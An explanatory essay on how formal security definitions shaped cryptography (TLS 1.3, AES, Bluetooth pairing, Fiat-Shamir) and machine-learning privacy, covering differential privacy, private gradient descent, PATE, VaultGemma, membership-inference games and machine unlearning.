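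The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains TLS, began drafting version 1.3 in 2014 and invited researchers to attack the drafts before release. The standard definition of key exchange requires that no attacker can tell the new key from a random string. TLS 1.2 doesn't meet this definition. It uses the same keys to protect users' data and to encrypt the last messages of the handshake, the exchange that sets up a connection, so an attacker can test a candidate key on those messages. This doesn't reveal the key, but it made TLS 1.2 very hard to analyse. The requirement influenced the design of TLS 1.3, which uses separate keys for the handshake and for users' data.

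The analysts also found a flaw in time to fix it. Cremers, van der Merwe and two colleagues modelled the tenth draft in Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs and attacks. They included a feature they expected in the next draft, which let a server ask the client (the user's side) to prove its identity after the handshake. They found that an attacker could use this feature to impersonate a client. The next draft contained both the feature and a fix. Another team had found the tenth draft secure, presumably because the feature wasn't officially in it yet.

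It's hard to say how much of the improvement in TLS 1.3 was due to definitions. Its designers removed several features that attacks had already discredited, including compression and the RC4 cipher, and analysts had much better tools than in 2008. TLS 1.2 also had proofs, yet in 2014 the Triple Handshake attack broke its client authentication by combining different kinds of handshake in a way no analysis had fully considered. Van der Merwe had also worked on some of the TLS 1.3 analyses, and finished her thesis before the final standard came out. She makes a good case that the process was better, but couldn't yet know how the protocol would hold up in use.

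### AES, which has no reduction

Much of the world's encrypted data depends on AES, a block cipher, which scrambles a fixed-size block of data under a key. Nobody has shown that breaking AES is at least as hard as solving a problem like factoring. NIST adopted it in 2001 after an open competition in which cryptographers attacked one another's candidates, and people trust it because two further decades of attempts to break it have failed. Rogaway says cryptographers had this kind of confidence before 1982.

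AES does have a formal definition to meet, though. An adversary submits blocks of its choice, receives either their AES encryptions under a random key or the outputs of a randomly chosen permutation, and has to tell which it received. Rogaway concedes that this adversary is unrealistically strong for typical uses of a block cipher, but defends the definition because AES seems to meet it and designers can build simple, provably secure systems from any cipher that does. With this definition, cryptanalysts can try to show that AES fails the test, while designers assume that it passes and prove results about larger systems.

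### The dispute over provable security

Koblitz and Menezes (2007), in *Another look at "provable security"*, argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography and frequently leads to misleading papers. In a later survey, they divide a security proof into a protocol description, definitions, assumptions and the proof itself, and collect failures of each.

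Their most striking case is Bluetooth pairing. Two devices agree on a key by sending each other points on an elliptic curve, each with coordinates $(x, y)$. To catch an intruder who replaces the points, each device computes a six-digit number from the exchange, and the owner checks that the two numbers match. Yehuda Lindell published a proof of security in 2009. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann presented an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations. The six-digit number depended only on the $x$-coordinates, so an intruder could set both $y$-coordinates to zero without being noticed. Each device would then compute a key of zero if its secret number was even. Both secret numbers were even with probability one quarter, and the devices then agreed on a key that the intruder knew. Lindell had treated each point as a single object and assumed that the six-digit number depended on all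 of it, so the version he analysed would have caught the intruder.

A proof can also be wrong, and relying on it can make a protocol less secure. Hugo Krawczyk designed a variant of a key agreement protocol and left out a check that his proof seemed to make unnecessary. The proof was flawed, and some versions of the protocol were vulnerable to the attack the check was meant to prevent.

Other proofs are correct but too loose to be useful. Suppose the best known method for solving a hard problem takes $2^{100}$ steps, and a reduction turns any attack of $T$ steps into a solution of $2^{60}\,T$ steps. The theorem then rules out only attacks of fewer than $2^{40}$ steps, and a laptop can run $2^{40}$ steps within an hour.

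Most models leave out side channels, such as running time and power consumption. A defence against one attack can also help another. Koblitz and Menezes describe adding dummy steps to a computation so that its timing doesn't reveal the key. But an attacker who can cause a fault at a chosen moment then learns which steps are dummies, because a fault in a dummy step doesn't change the output.

Goldreich (2006) replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* soon after their original article appeared online, and called its claims "utterly wrong". His main argument is that the designer's intuition is least reliable where it matters, because the attacker moves after the designer has finished and looks for situations that the designer didn't foresee. Every proof needs an assumption, but he argues that a proof is still better than just assuming that the system is secure, because people can judge simple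 assumptions much better than complicated ones. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Hard problems have such proofs if some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most people find that assumption easy to believe, even though intuition suggests that hard problems can't have such proofs.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Goldreich says his essay is about research and not its application, whereas the Bluetooth case is about what a manufacturer may conclude from a published theorem. That case is also a poor argument for relying on intuition, since the problem was an inexact description of the protocol. Koblitz and Menezes grant that proofs rule out some kinds of attack and force authors to be precise, and that trouble in finding a proof can point to a weakness. Both sides also dislike the term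 "provable security". Koblitz and Menezes would rather speak of an argument, and Goldreich thinks "provable" adds nothing.

### Proving false statements

A more recent result concerns the idealised models used in many of these proofs. Some proof systems let a weak computer check that a powerful one has run a long program correctly. In the basic version, the checker sends random challenges that the prover can't predict. The Fiat-Shamir method removes this exchange by having the prover calculate each challenge from the messages so far, using a hash function, which scrambles its input into a short string. Proofs of security usually treat the hash function as a *random oracle*, a source of truly random answers that everyone can consult. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi had shown long before that a protocol can be secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function, though they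 had designed their protocol to fail in this way.

In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov attacked a standard proof system of a kind used in practice. Their attack relied on the fact that a real hash function, unlike a random oracle, is a short program that another program can contain. They wrote a program that computes the hash function and can therefore work out the challenge in advance. They could then get the system to accept a proof that this program had produced an output it did not produce.

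Opinions differ on how much this matters in practice. Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) treats the result as part of a wider problem, that ideal models can make people confident in totally insecure schemes. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the circumstances still highly contrived and doesn't expect real-world attacks to follow. The attacker needs some control over the program whose output the proof is about, so a service that accepts programs from strangers is at more risk than one that runs only its own. Rogaway, who helped to popularise random oracles, had argued in 2004 that a proof using them is still a proof, and that ordinary models are unrealistic too because they ignore time, power and radiation. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't help anyone decide which unrealistic features are dangerous, and for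 this proof system people found out by attacking it.

### Several causes working together

Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot made a more general criticism in 2017, in a survey of attempts to turn security into a science. A theorem gives certainty only about a model, and whether the model fits a real system has to be checked by observation. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no number of failed attacks can prove it secure. They also found that security researchers often fail to distinguish what has been proved about a model from what has been observed in real systems. By their standard, the claim that formal definitions made cryptography advance is empirical, and the evidence for it is a handful of cases with no control group.

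Those cases support the weak form, as long as definitions count as one cause among several. When a browser encrypts a message under TLS 1.3 with AES, the definition of authenticated encryption specifies exactly what the encryption has to achieve. A reduction shows that an attacker who breaks the encryption could also tell AES from a random permutation. The assumption that nobody can do this is credible because cryptanalysts have tried in public for decades. Without the definition, the designers could have repeated the mistake in dual counter mode. They also needed the assumption and the attempts to refute it, which gave them most of their reason to think that their scheme met the definition.

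## Differential privacy, the formal definition machine learning already has

Differential privacy specifies what a training algorithm must achieve, much as the definition of authenticated encryption does for TLS. Researchers working on statistical databases introduced it in 2006, after finding that a more obvious definition was impossible to meet.

### An aim no useful database can meet

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database that publishes statistics should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork notes in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that this came five years before semantic security, which applies the same standard to ciphertexts.

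*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) proves that no useful database can meet the standard. Suppose a woman's exact height is sensitive, and a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can then calculate her exact height, though that fact alone reveals little about it.

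Their general proof uses a one-time pad. Suppose the hospital publishes a table of illnesses by age group. The table is useful only if readers couldn't have predicted all of it, so to them it contains some randomness. An informant who has seen the records turns this randomness into a string of bits, uses them to encrypt one patient's diagnosis, and hands out the result. Anyone with the table can derive the same bits and decrypt the diagnosis, which is otherwise meaningless. The hospital can't prevent this by adding small random errors, because the informant can use a form of error correction that extracts the same bits from any two similar tables.

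Dwork and Naor admit that this informant is arguably contrived. But Dalenius's aim covers every attacker, so one is enough to refute it.

Encryption avoids this problem because the clinic has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't, so a ciphertext can be useful to the clinic and worthless to the eavesdropper. With a database, no such key separates the person who reads the statistics from the person who attacks them, and they may be the same person with the same access. Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* notes that protecting privacy here is still a challenge even when the owner fully controls who gets the data and what they use it for.

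### A promise about taking part

Terry Gross loses her privacy in this example even if she isn't in the database, so staying out of it wouldn't have protected her. Dwork and Frank McSherry therefore replaced Dalenius's absolute promise with a relative one. Any consequence of the published output should be almost equally likely whether or not your record is in the data.

Let $M$ be a randomised algorithm, such as a training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be any two datasets that differ in one record. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

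$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Dwork's original definition has $\delta = 0$. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ give more privacy, and at $\varepsilon = 0$ the output can't depend on the data.

A simple count shows how an algorithm can satisfy this. Suppose 412 of the hospital's patients have diabetes, and the figure would be 411 without you. The hospital adds random noise $x$ with probability density proportional to $e^{-|x|/\sigma}$ and publishes the result, $r$. The density of $r$ with your record, divided by its density without, is

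$$e^{(|r-411|-|r-412|)/\sigma} \le e^{1/\sigma},$$

because no number is more than 1 further from 411 than from 412. The same bound holds the other way round, so $\sigma = 1/\varepsilon$ is enough. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the published count is off by 10 on average, which is tolerable for 412 patients and trivial for 41,200. In general, Dwork scales the noise to the largest change that one person can make to the answer, which she calls the sensitivity. A table of diabetics by region needs no more noise in each cell than the single count did, because adding or removing one patient affects only one cell.

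The definition limits the *ratio* of two probabilities, whereas the advantage in the chosen-plaintext game is a difference. A limit on the difference could allow an algorithm that picks one of the hospital's $n$ patients at random and publishes the whole record. Your presence changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most $1/n$, yet the algorithm exposes somebody every time. A limit on the ratio rules this algorithm out, because the chance of publishing your record is $1/n$ if you are in the data and zero if you aren't. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity*, likewise concluded that the standard measure of the difference between distributions wasn't good enough for this purpose.

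The term $\delta$ is roughly the probability that the limit on the ratio fails. Designers need it because the Gaussian noise used in training can, very rarely, produce an output with a much larger ratio. It has to be tiny, since $\delta = 1/n$ would allow the record-publishing algorithm. The course notes *Differential Privacy* recommend a value much smaller than $1/n$.

### What an attacker can conclude

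Suppose the insurance clerk wants to know whether your record was in the training data. By Bayes' rule, after seeing an output $o$, the clerk should multiply the prior odds by the ratio of the two probabilities of $o$. When $\delta = 0$, this gives

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{in} \mid o]}{\Pr[\text{out} \mid o]} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\frac{\Pr[\text{in}]}{\Pr[\text{out}]}.$$

If the clerk starts with even odds, the probability that you were in the data can rise to at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$.

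| $\varepsilon$ | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 51% | 1.04% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

The hospital's requirement that the clerk be right at most 51% of the time therefore follows from $\varepsilon = 0.04$. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the theorem is still true but promises almost nothing to someone whose membership is a coin flip. (A particular attack may do much worse than the table allows, but the proof no longer guarantees it.)

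These limits apply even if the clerk knows every other record in the data and has unlimited computing power. Differential privacy therefore needs no hardness assumption, and in this respect it is closer to Shannon's perfect secrecy than to everyday encryption. Cryptography gained a great deal by considering only efficient attackers, but the same restriction helps differential privacy little in some cases where one server holds all the data. *Limits of Computational Differential Privacy* shows that, for answers made up of a fixed number of real numbers and for many measures of usefulness, any algorithm that is private against efficient attackers can be converted into one that is private against all attackers and about as useful. This doesn't settle whether the restriction would help in training, because a model with a billion parameters is a much bigger answer than those the result covers.

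### Composition, post-processing and groups

If the hospital answers the same question a hundred times with fresh noise, the clerk can average the answers and remove most of the noise. Differential privacy accounts for this because the ratios for separate releases multiply, so their values of $\varepsilon$ add up. A hundred answers at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ give a total of $\varepsilon = 10$. The rule holds even if the clerk chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. In Canetti's framework, a secure part stays secure in a larger system, but with differential privacy, each further use of the data weakens the guarantee by a known amount. People who use differential privacy often describe this as spending a privacy budget.

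Nothing done later with an output can increase $\varepsilon$ unless it goes back to the data, a property called *post-processing*. Dwork's example is an insurer who consults a database before deciding whether to cover Terry Gross. Her presence in the database can't much affect the probability of any published output, so it can't much affect the probability of a refusal based on that output. If the hospital trains its model's parameters privately, the guarantee covers unlimited queries and even theft of the whole model, because every prediction is computed from those parameters.

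The protection weakens for groups. When $c$ people's records are considered together, the ratio can reach $e^{c\varepsilon}$, which is about 148 for a family of five at $\varepsilon = 1$. Dwork regards this as unavoidable, since the purpose of the statistics is to reveal facts about large groups.

### Private gradient descent

In ordinary training, one very unusual patient can produce a huge gradient and noticeably change the model. Differentially private gradient descent, which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, limits how much any one patient's gradient can change the model, then adds random noise to hide that change.

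1. Choose a batch by including each record with the same small probability, independently of the others.
2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of the loss on each record in the batch separately.
3. If a gradient is longer than a fixed length $C$, shrink it to length $C$. This is called clipping.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate.
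5. Divide by the expected batch size $B$ and move the parameters by a small multiple $\eta$ of the result.

In one line, a step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} g_i \min\!\Big(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

A single record can now change the sum by at most $C$, just as a single patient could change the count of diabetics by at most 1. Each step uses the data again, so the privacy loss accumulates. Simply adding the losses from each step would make long training runs unworkable, because a total of $\varepsilon = 2$ over 100,000 steps would allow only 0.00002 per step. Programs called privacy accountants calculate a much lower total, partly because most steps don't use a given record and an attacker can't tell which ones do.

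### PATE

Private aggregation of teacher ensembles (PATE) adds noise to its teacher models' votes without changing the training algorithm. Papernot uses it as an example of a privacy guarantee that people can understand intuitively.

Suppose the hospital has 100,000 records. It splits them into 250 groups of 400 and trains a separate "teacher" model on each group. Every teacher then predicts a diagnosis for each of a set of non-sensitive, unlabelled patient records. The hospital counts these predictions as votes, adds noise to the counts, and labels each record with the diagnosis that has the highest noisy count. It trains a "student" model on the labelled records and publishes only the student. Your record was in one group, so it can change at most one of the 250 votes on each unlabelled record. Training and using the student only post-processes the noisy labels, so the privacy loss stops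 growing once the student has its labels, however many people use it.

Papernot and his collaborators later changed the method so that the student gets a label only when the teachers agree strongly. If 240 teachers vote for diabetes, one changed vote is very unlikely to alter the result, so releasing the label reveals little about any one patient. The label is also more likely to be correct. Papernot takes this as a sign that privacy and good generalisation can support each other, which is fair for typical patients. For patients with rare conditions, the teachers may seldom agree, so the student would learn little about them.

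### What the definition leaves open

Differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from learning facts about you from other people's data. If the hospital's model shows that a certain pattern of blood values indicates diabetes, an insurer who knows your blood values can apply that finding to you. Training the model without your record would have revealed the same pattern. This is the same kind of inference as the one about Terry Gross's height. The definition allows it by design, because forbidding it would mean returning to Dalenius's impossible aim.

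Someone also has to choose $\varepsilon$. The definition gives each value a meaning but can't determine how much risk is acceptable, just as the chosen-plaintext game can't determine how long a key should be. Key length is easier to choose, though, because a somewhat longer key adds almost no computation and makes the known attacks infeasible, whereas a smaller $\varepsilon$ always means more noise.

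The most easily overlooked choice is what counts as one record. If a patient visited the hospital twenty times and each visit is a record, then a guarantee for single records at $\varepsilon = 1$ becomes $\varepsilon = 20$ for the patient, which is no useful protection. Definitions also vary in what "differ in one record" means. Dwork adds or removes a record, while Papernot's version replaces one, which amounts to a removal and an addition and can double $\varepsilon$. Two systems with the same advertised $\varepsilon$ may therefore offer quite different protection.

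### VaultGemma

In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, then the largest openly available model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports a guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2.0$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads.

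The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences. Each of the 100,000 steps used about 518,000 sequences, so an average sequence was used in about four steps. The noise multiplier $\sigma$ was 0.61. Because the algorithm adds noise to a billion coordinates, the noise vector is about 19,000 times as long as the longest gradient it allows from any one sequence. Private training needs enormous batches because this noise would overwhelm the signal from a batch of, say, a thousand sequences. The team also implemented the random sampling that the privacy proof assumes, with a correction for fixed batch sizes.

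The unit makes the guarantee weaker than it may sound. The team cut some documents into several sequences and used some documents up to seven times, and every copy counts separately. For a fact about you in a document that appeared seven times, the limit on the ratio rises from $e^2 \approx 7.4$ to at least $e^{14}$, about 1.2 million. If your telephone number is on a hundred web pages, the theorem gives it no meaningful protection. Also, $\delta$ is about $1/n$, not far below it. This matters less than the record-publishing example suggests, because Gaussian noise fails gradually and doesn't suddenly print a whole record, but the stated $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ alone wouldn't rule out such a sudden failure.

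The VaultGemma team make a good argument for protecting the whole of training. Many developers take an ordinary model and use differential privacy only for fine-tuning, when they adapt it to a task. Anything the model memorised earlier stays in it, so calling the result private can give a false sense of security. VaultGemma has a similar but much smaller gap, because it reuses the non-private tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) from earlier Gemma models.

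The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size, and GPT-2, an older one. The first three rows are test scores from the VaultGemma team. The last two, from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), are FactScores, the percentage of claims in a model's text that a reference source supports.

| Measure (%) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
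|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| FactScore, topics in AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| FactScore, topics in science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

The VaultGemma team conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Privacy may not account for the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe. But the large loss on TriviaQA is what you would expect from the definition. If a fact occurs in only one sequence, including that sequence can raise the probability that the model states the fact to at most 7.4 times what it would otherwise be, plus $\delta$. If that probability was almost zero without the sequence, it stays almost zero with it. The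 same limit applies to a patient's diagnosis and a minor poet's birthplace if they are equally rare.

### Measuring leakage against the bound

A proof of privacy can contain mistakes, and so can the code that is supposed to implement it. An audit looks for them by attacking the system. Suppose the hospital repeats its training many times and includes a made-up record in half the runs. An attacker examines each model and says whether the record was included. Let $t$ be how often the attacker says "yes" when it was, and $f$ how often when it wasn't. Differential privacy requires $t \le e^{\varepsilon} f + \delta$, so

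$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{t - \delta}{f}.$$

If the attacker catches 30% of the runs that included the record and raises false alarms in 1% of the runs that didn't, then $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 30 \approx 3.4$. A hospital that claimed $\varepsilon = 2$ would have an error somewhere, since at that value an attacker with a 1% false alarm rate can catch at most 7.4% of the runs that included the record. With few runs, the measured rates are uncertain, and a careful auditor allows for that. A weak result proves much less, because it may mean either that the system leaks little or that the attacker was poor.

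The VaultGemma team ran a simpler test that roughly compares measured memorisation with the privacy guarantee but doesn't estimate $\varepsilon$. They prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with small changes. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, but some in every ordinary Gemma model they tested.

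The theorem implies this result for text that occurs only once. The chance that the model reproduces an unguessable passage is at most about $\delta$, or one in nine billion, so a million samples should yield nothing. The test is more informative for repeated text, where the theorem's guarantee is weak. But a model with a far larger $\varepsilon$ might also have passed, because an attacker can often detect that a passage was in the training data long before the model will reproduce it.

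### Does protecting the training data make a model useless?

Villa and colleagues claim that protecting training data this way fundamentally conflicts with a model's usefulness. They use a game based on differential privacy. The attacker chooses $n-1$ training records and two candidates for the last one. The challenger flips a coin to pick a candidate, trains a model on all $n$ records and gives it to the attacker, who guesses which candidate was in the data. They assume that no attacker can win with probability greater than $\tfrac12 + \alpha$.

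Now train a classifier on $n$ pictures of cats and dogs, and swap the labels one picture at a time until every cat is called a dog and every dog a cat. Each swap is a round of the game, with the correctly and the wrongly labelled picture as the two candidates. The attacker can test the model on a new picture and use its answer as a guess, so a single swap can change the probability of any particular answer by at most $2\alpha$. All $n$ swaps together change it by at most $2n\alpha$. But if the algorithm pays no attention to what the labels are called, a model trained on swapped labels should be just as good at giving swapped answers. If its accuracy is $p$, the probability that it calls a new cat or dog by its usual name has fallen from $p$ to $1-p$. Therefore $2p - 1 \le 2n\alpha$, or

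$$p \le \tfrac12 + n\alpha.$$

The proof is sound, but the conclusion that such a classifier is hardly better than a coin flip depends on $\alpha$ being negligible, which Villa and colleagues assume by analogy with cryptography. Unless $\alpha$ is well below $1/n$, the bound allows perfect accuracy. With the hospital's 51% limit, $\alpha$ is 0.01, so the theorem puts no limit on accuracy once there are 50 training records.

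A small example shows that accuracy is possible. Suppose a program can already sort the pictures into two piles and uses 1,000 correctly labelled pictures to decide which pile to call "cat". It counts the labels that support one naming, subtracts the number that support the other, adds noise, and chooses the naming that comes out ahead. Changing one label changes the difference by 2, so noise of scale $2/\varepsilon$ gives $\varepsilon$-differential privacy. At $\varepsilon = 0.04$, which keeps the attacker to 51%, the scale is 50. The true difference is 1,000, and the chance that noise reverses it is $\tfrac12 e^{-20}$, about one in a billion. Real classifiers have far more to learn than one name, and VaultGemma shows that privacy makes them less accurate, but they still do better than chance.

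Dwork, McSherry and colleagues had used a similar argument twenty years earlier but drew a different lesson. They noted that changing the records one at a time shows that useful output requires non-negligible leakage, so they allowed it in their definitions. The cryptographic requirement of negligible leakage, copied unchanged, is impossible to meet with useful output, as Dalenius's aim was. A constant $\varepsilon$ avoids this problem because the effects of a thousand records can add up to something useful while each record's effect remains hard to detect.

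Villa and colleagues are more convincing when they call it overkill to treat every training record as confidential. They suggest handling confidential data separately, removing it before training, or forbidding answers that reveal it. Any of these might preserve the minor poet's birthplace while protecting the diagnosis. But as they acknowledge, each requires someone to identify the confidential information first. Differential privacy has an exact definition partly because it does not require this.

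## Privacy requirements with competing definitions

Differential privacy gives one exact meaning to the claim that a trained model protects its training data, but the hospital might have a different requirement. It might want to hide patients' diagnoses but not the fact that they were patients, or it might have to remove one patient's record from a model it has already trained. People call all of these privacy, but a model can meet one requirement and fail another.

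### Membership, attributes and reconstruction

*Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin et al., 2022) collected the security games that researchers had written for attacks on training data. The basic game for membership inference goes as follows.

1. The challenger draws $n$ records at random from the population and trains a model on them.
2. It flips a coin. On heads it picks one of the training records at random, and on tails it draws a fresh record from the population.
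3. It gives the adversary the model and the chosen record.
4. The adversary says whether the record came from the training data, and wins if it is right.

Small changes to a game can matter. Some researchers exclude the training records when they draw the fresh one, which sounds tidier. But suppose half of all records are the same blank form. The training data almost certainly include it, so in this version a fresh record is almost never blank, while about half of the training records are. An adversary who says "in" for every blank form has an advantage of about one half without looking at the model. (Most real records don't repeat like this, and Salem and colleagues count the choice among the less important ones.)

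*Attribute inference* means working out a missing part of a record, such as the diagnosis. The first two steps are the same, but the adversary gets only the rest of the record and has to supply the missing part. It doesn't have to guess the coin, which is there to provide a baseline:

$$\mathrm{Adv} = \Pr[\text{right} \mid \text{training record}] - \Pr[\text{right} \mid \text{fresh record}].$$

The subtraction removes whatever the adversary could infer about anyone from general patterns in the model. A related game, model inversion, draws the record only from the population, so such inferences count as a loss of privacy. Salem and colleagues say it is debatable whether these inferences should count.

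*Reconstruction* means recovering a whole record. The challenger starts with $n-1$ fixed records, all known to the adversary. It draws the last record $z$ from a distribution that represents what the adversary could have expected, trains on all $n$, and the adversary outputs a guess $\tilde z$. Training is $(\eta, \gamma)$-robust if, for every choice of the fixed records and every adversary,

$$\Pr[\ell(z, \tilde z) \le \eta] \le \gamma,$$

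where $\ell$ measures the error in the guess. To interpret $\gamma$, you have to compare it with the success rate of the best blind guess.

| Game | Who picks the target record | Who picks the other records | What the adversary must output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Challenger, at random | Challenger, at random | In or out |
| Membership, stronger version | Adversary | Challenger, at random | In or out |
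| Attribute | Challenger, at random | Challenger, at random | The missing part |
| Reconstruction | Challenger, at random | Fixed in advance, known to the adversary | The whole record |
| Differential privacy | Adversary, who names two candidates | Adversary | Which candidate was in |

Villa and colleagues used the game in the last row for their argument about cats and dogs. Limiting the adversary's advantage in that game also limits it in the basic membership game, because an adversary who may choose everything can choose at random and then run any membership attack. The same holds for reconstruction, although Salem and colleagues prove this only for attacks that succeed at least half the time.

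Protection against membership inference also protects against attribute inference, because an attacker can turn any attribute attack into a membership attack. Given a full record, the attacker hides one attribute, such as a diagnosis, runs the attribute attack, and guesses that the record was in the training data if the attack recovers the diagnosis. This membership attack has the same advantage as the attribute attack. Protection against attribute inference also limits membership inference, but the limit is weaker by a factor of $m$, the number of values the attribute can take. With three possible diagnoses, a limit of 0.02 on the advantage of attribute attacks gives a limit of 0.06 for membership attacks. With a thousand, the limit would be 20, which rules out nothing because an advantage cannot exceed 1.

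Salem and colleagues prove that a model can resist membership inference without resisting reconstruction, even though recovering a record seems harder than recognising one. Suppose a hospital publishes the exact total weight of its 10,000 patients. Someone who knows only your weight learns almost nothing about whether you were among them, but someone who knows the other 9,999 weights can subtract them from the total to get yours. The reconstruction adversary succeeds by knowing more. If the membership adversary has the same knowledge, then resisting membership inference does imply resisting reconstruction. They conclude that no single game is best, and that people should design one to fit the threat they face.

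### An attack that is right 51% of the time

The basic membership game measures an average over randomly drawn records. So does the hospital's requirement that the insurance clerk be right at most 51% of the time.

Suppose the clerk asks about 10,000 people, half of whom were in the training data. One attack identifies 200 of the 5,000 training records with certainty and guesses at random for the other 9,800 people. It is right about 200 + 4,900 = 5,100 times, or 51%. A second attack has a 51% chance of being right about each person, so it also gets about 5,100 answers right, but when it identifies someone as being in the data, the odds that it is right are only 51 to 49. Both attacks stay within the hospital's limit, yet the first exposes 200 patients with certainty. Differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0.04$ and $\delta = 0$, which also implies the 51% limit, would have ruled out the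 first attack.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues use a similar pair of attacks to argue that accuracy is the wrong measure. They recommend reporting the true-positive rate, the share of training records that an attack correctly identifies, at a very low false-positive rate, such as one outsider wrongly flagged per thousand. By this measure the attack that recognises 200 patients scores 4%, and it flags no outsiders. The other attack could reach the low false-positive rate only by discarding nearly all its "yes" answers at random. It would then identify about 0.104% of the training records, barely more than the 0.1% of outsiders it would wrongly flag.

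The false-positive rate has to be very low because training records may be rare among the people the clerk asks about. If one applicant in 101 was in the training data, an attack that identifies 30% of training records and wrongly flags 1% of the other applicants is wrong about three out of four times it flags someone.

Carlini and colleagues tested the simple attack that treats a low loss as a sign of membership. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and held back another 25,000. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but it could not reliably identify pictures from the training data. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it was always right that they had not been in the training data.

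A typical patient's record has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, so a low loss may only mean that the record is easy to predict. Carlini and colleagues therefore train many models of their own, some with the target record and some without. They fit a bell curve to the record's losses in each group, then check which curve makes its loss on the hospital's model more probable. At low false-positive rates, this attack identifies ten times as many training records as earlier attacks.

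Researchers still use this measure. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) calls the low false-positive range "critical" and reports its gains there. But the measure needs a lot of data, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that running the standard game properly often requires training too many models. According to *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), outsiders usually can't estimate the false-positive rate for a large commercial model because they don't know what the training data were or how the company sampled them. One exception is a person who planted a random string in the data beforehand and can compare the model's loss on it with its loss on other strings that could have been chosen.

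Carlini's measure is better than accuracy for the hospital, but it still describes a sample. If one patient in a million has a record so unusual that any model trained on it reveals it, a test on 10,000 people will probably not include that patient. A guarantee for that patient requires a game in which the adversary picks the record.

### Deleting a record from a trained model

Suppose Ann asks the hospital to delete her record. The hospital can easily erase it from the archive, but the model's parameters still depend on it. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation provides for erasure in some circumstances, but it doesn't define how to test a trained model for what remains of a deleted record, as Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out in *Deletion You Can Check*.

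The strictest definition compares deletion with retraining. Training is random, so *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) requires the deletion procedure to produce every possible model with the same probability as training from scratch without Ann's data. Retraining meets this requirement automatically but takes a lot of computation. The hospital can reduce the computation by training a separate model on each group of records, as PATE does with its teachers, because it then has to retrain only the model for Ann's group.

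One kind of approximate definition requires the parameters to end up close to those of a model retrained without the deleted records. Another, certified deletion, requires the deletion procedure and some reference algorithm that never receives those records to satisfy the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ inequality from differential privacy in both directions. Certified deletion doesn't ensure that the model stays useful, because a procedure that always returns a blank model meets the definition perfectly.

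*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) identifies a serious problem with looking only at parameters. Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, an estimate of patients' weight, and its loss on a patient of weight $x$ is $\tfrac12(\theta - x)^2$. The gradient for that patient is $\theta - x$. If Ann weighs 100 kg and shares a batch with someone who weighs 60 kg, the average gradient is $\theta - 80$. Two other patients, who weigh 70 and 90 kg, give the same average gradient, so training on them would have moved $\theta$ to the same place, and no one could tell from $\theta$ alone which pair the hospital used.

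If deletion only means having parameters that training without Ann could have produced, the hospital can meet the definition by doing nothing. A training log doesn't help, because the hospital could replace Ann's batch with the other pair wherever it appears in the log, and a verifier who recomputed every step would find nothing wrong. Thudi, Papernot and colleagues call this *forging*. They conclude that deletion is well defined only for the algorithm, and that an owner can at most prove to an auditor that it ran a particular algorithm. They compare this with the move that led to differential privacy, which is also a property of an algorithm and not of its output.

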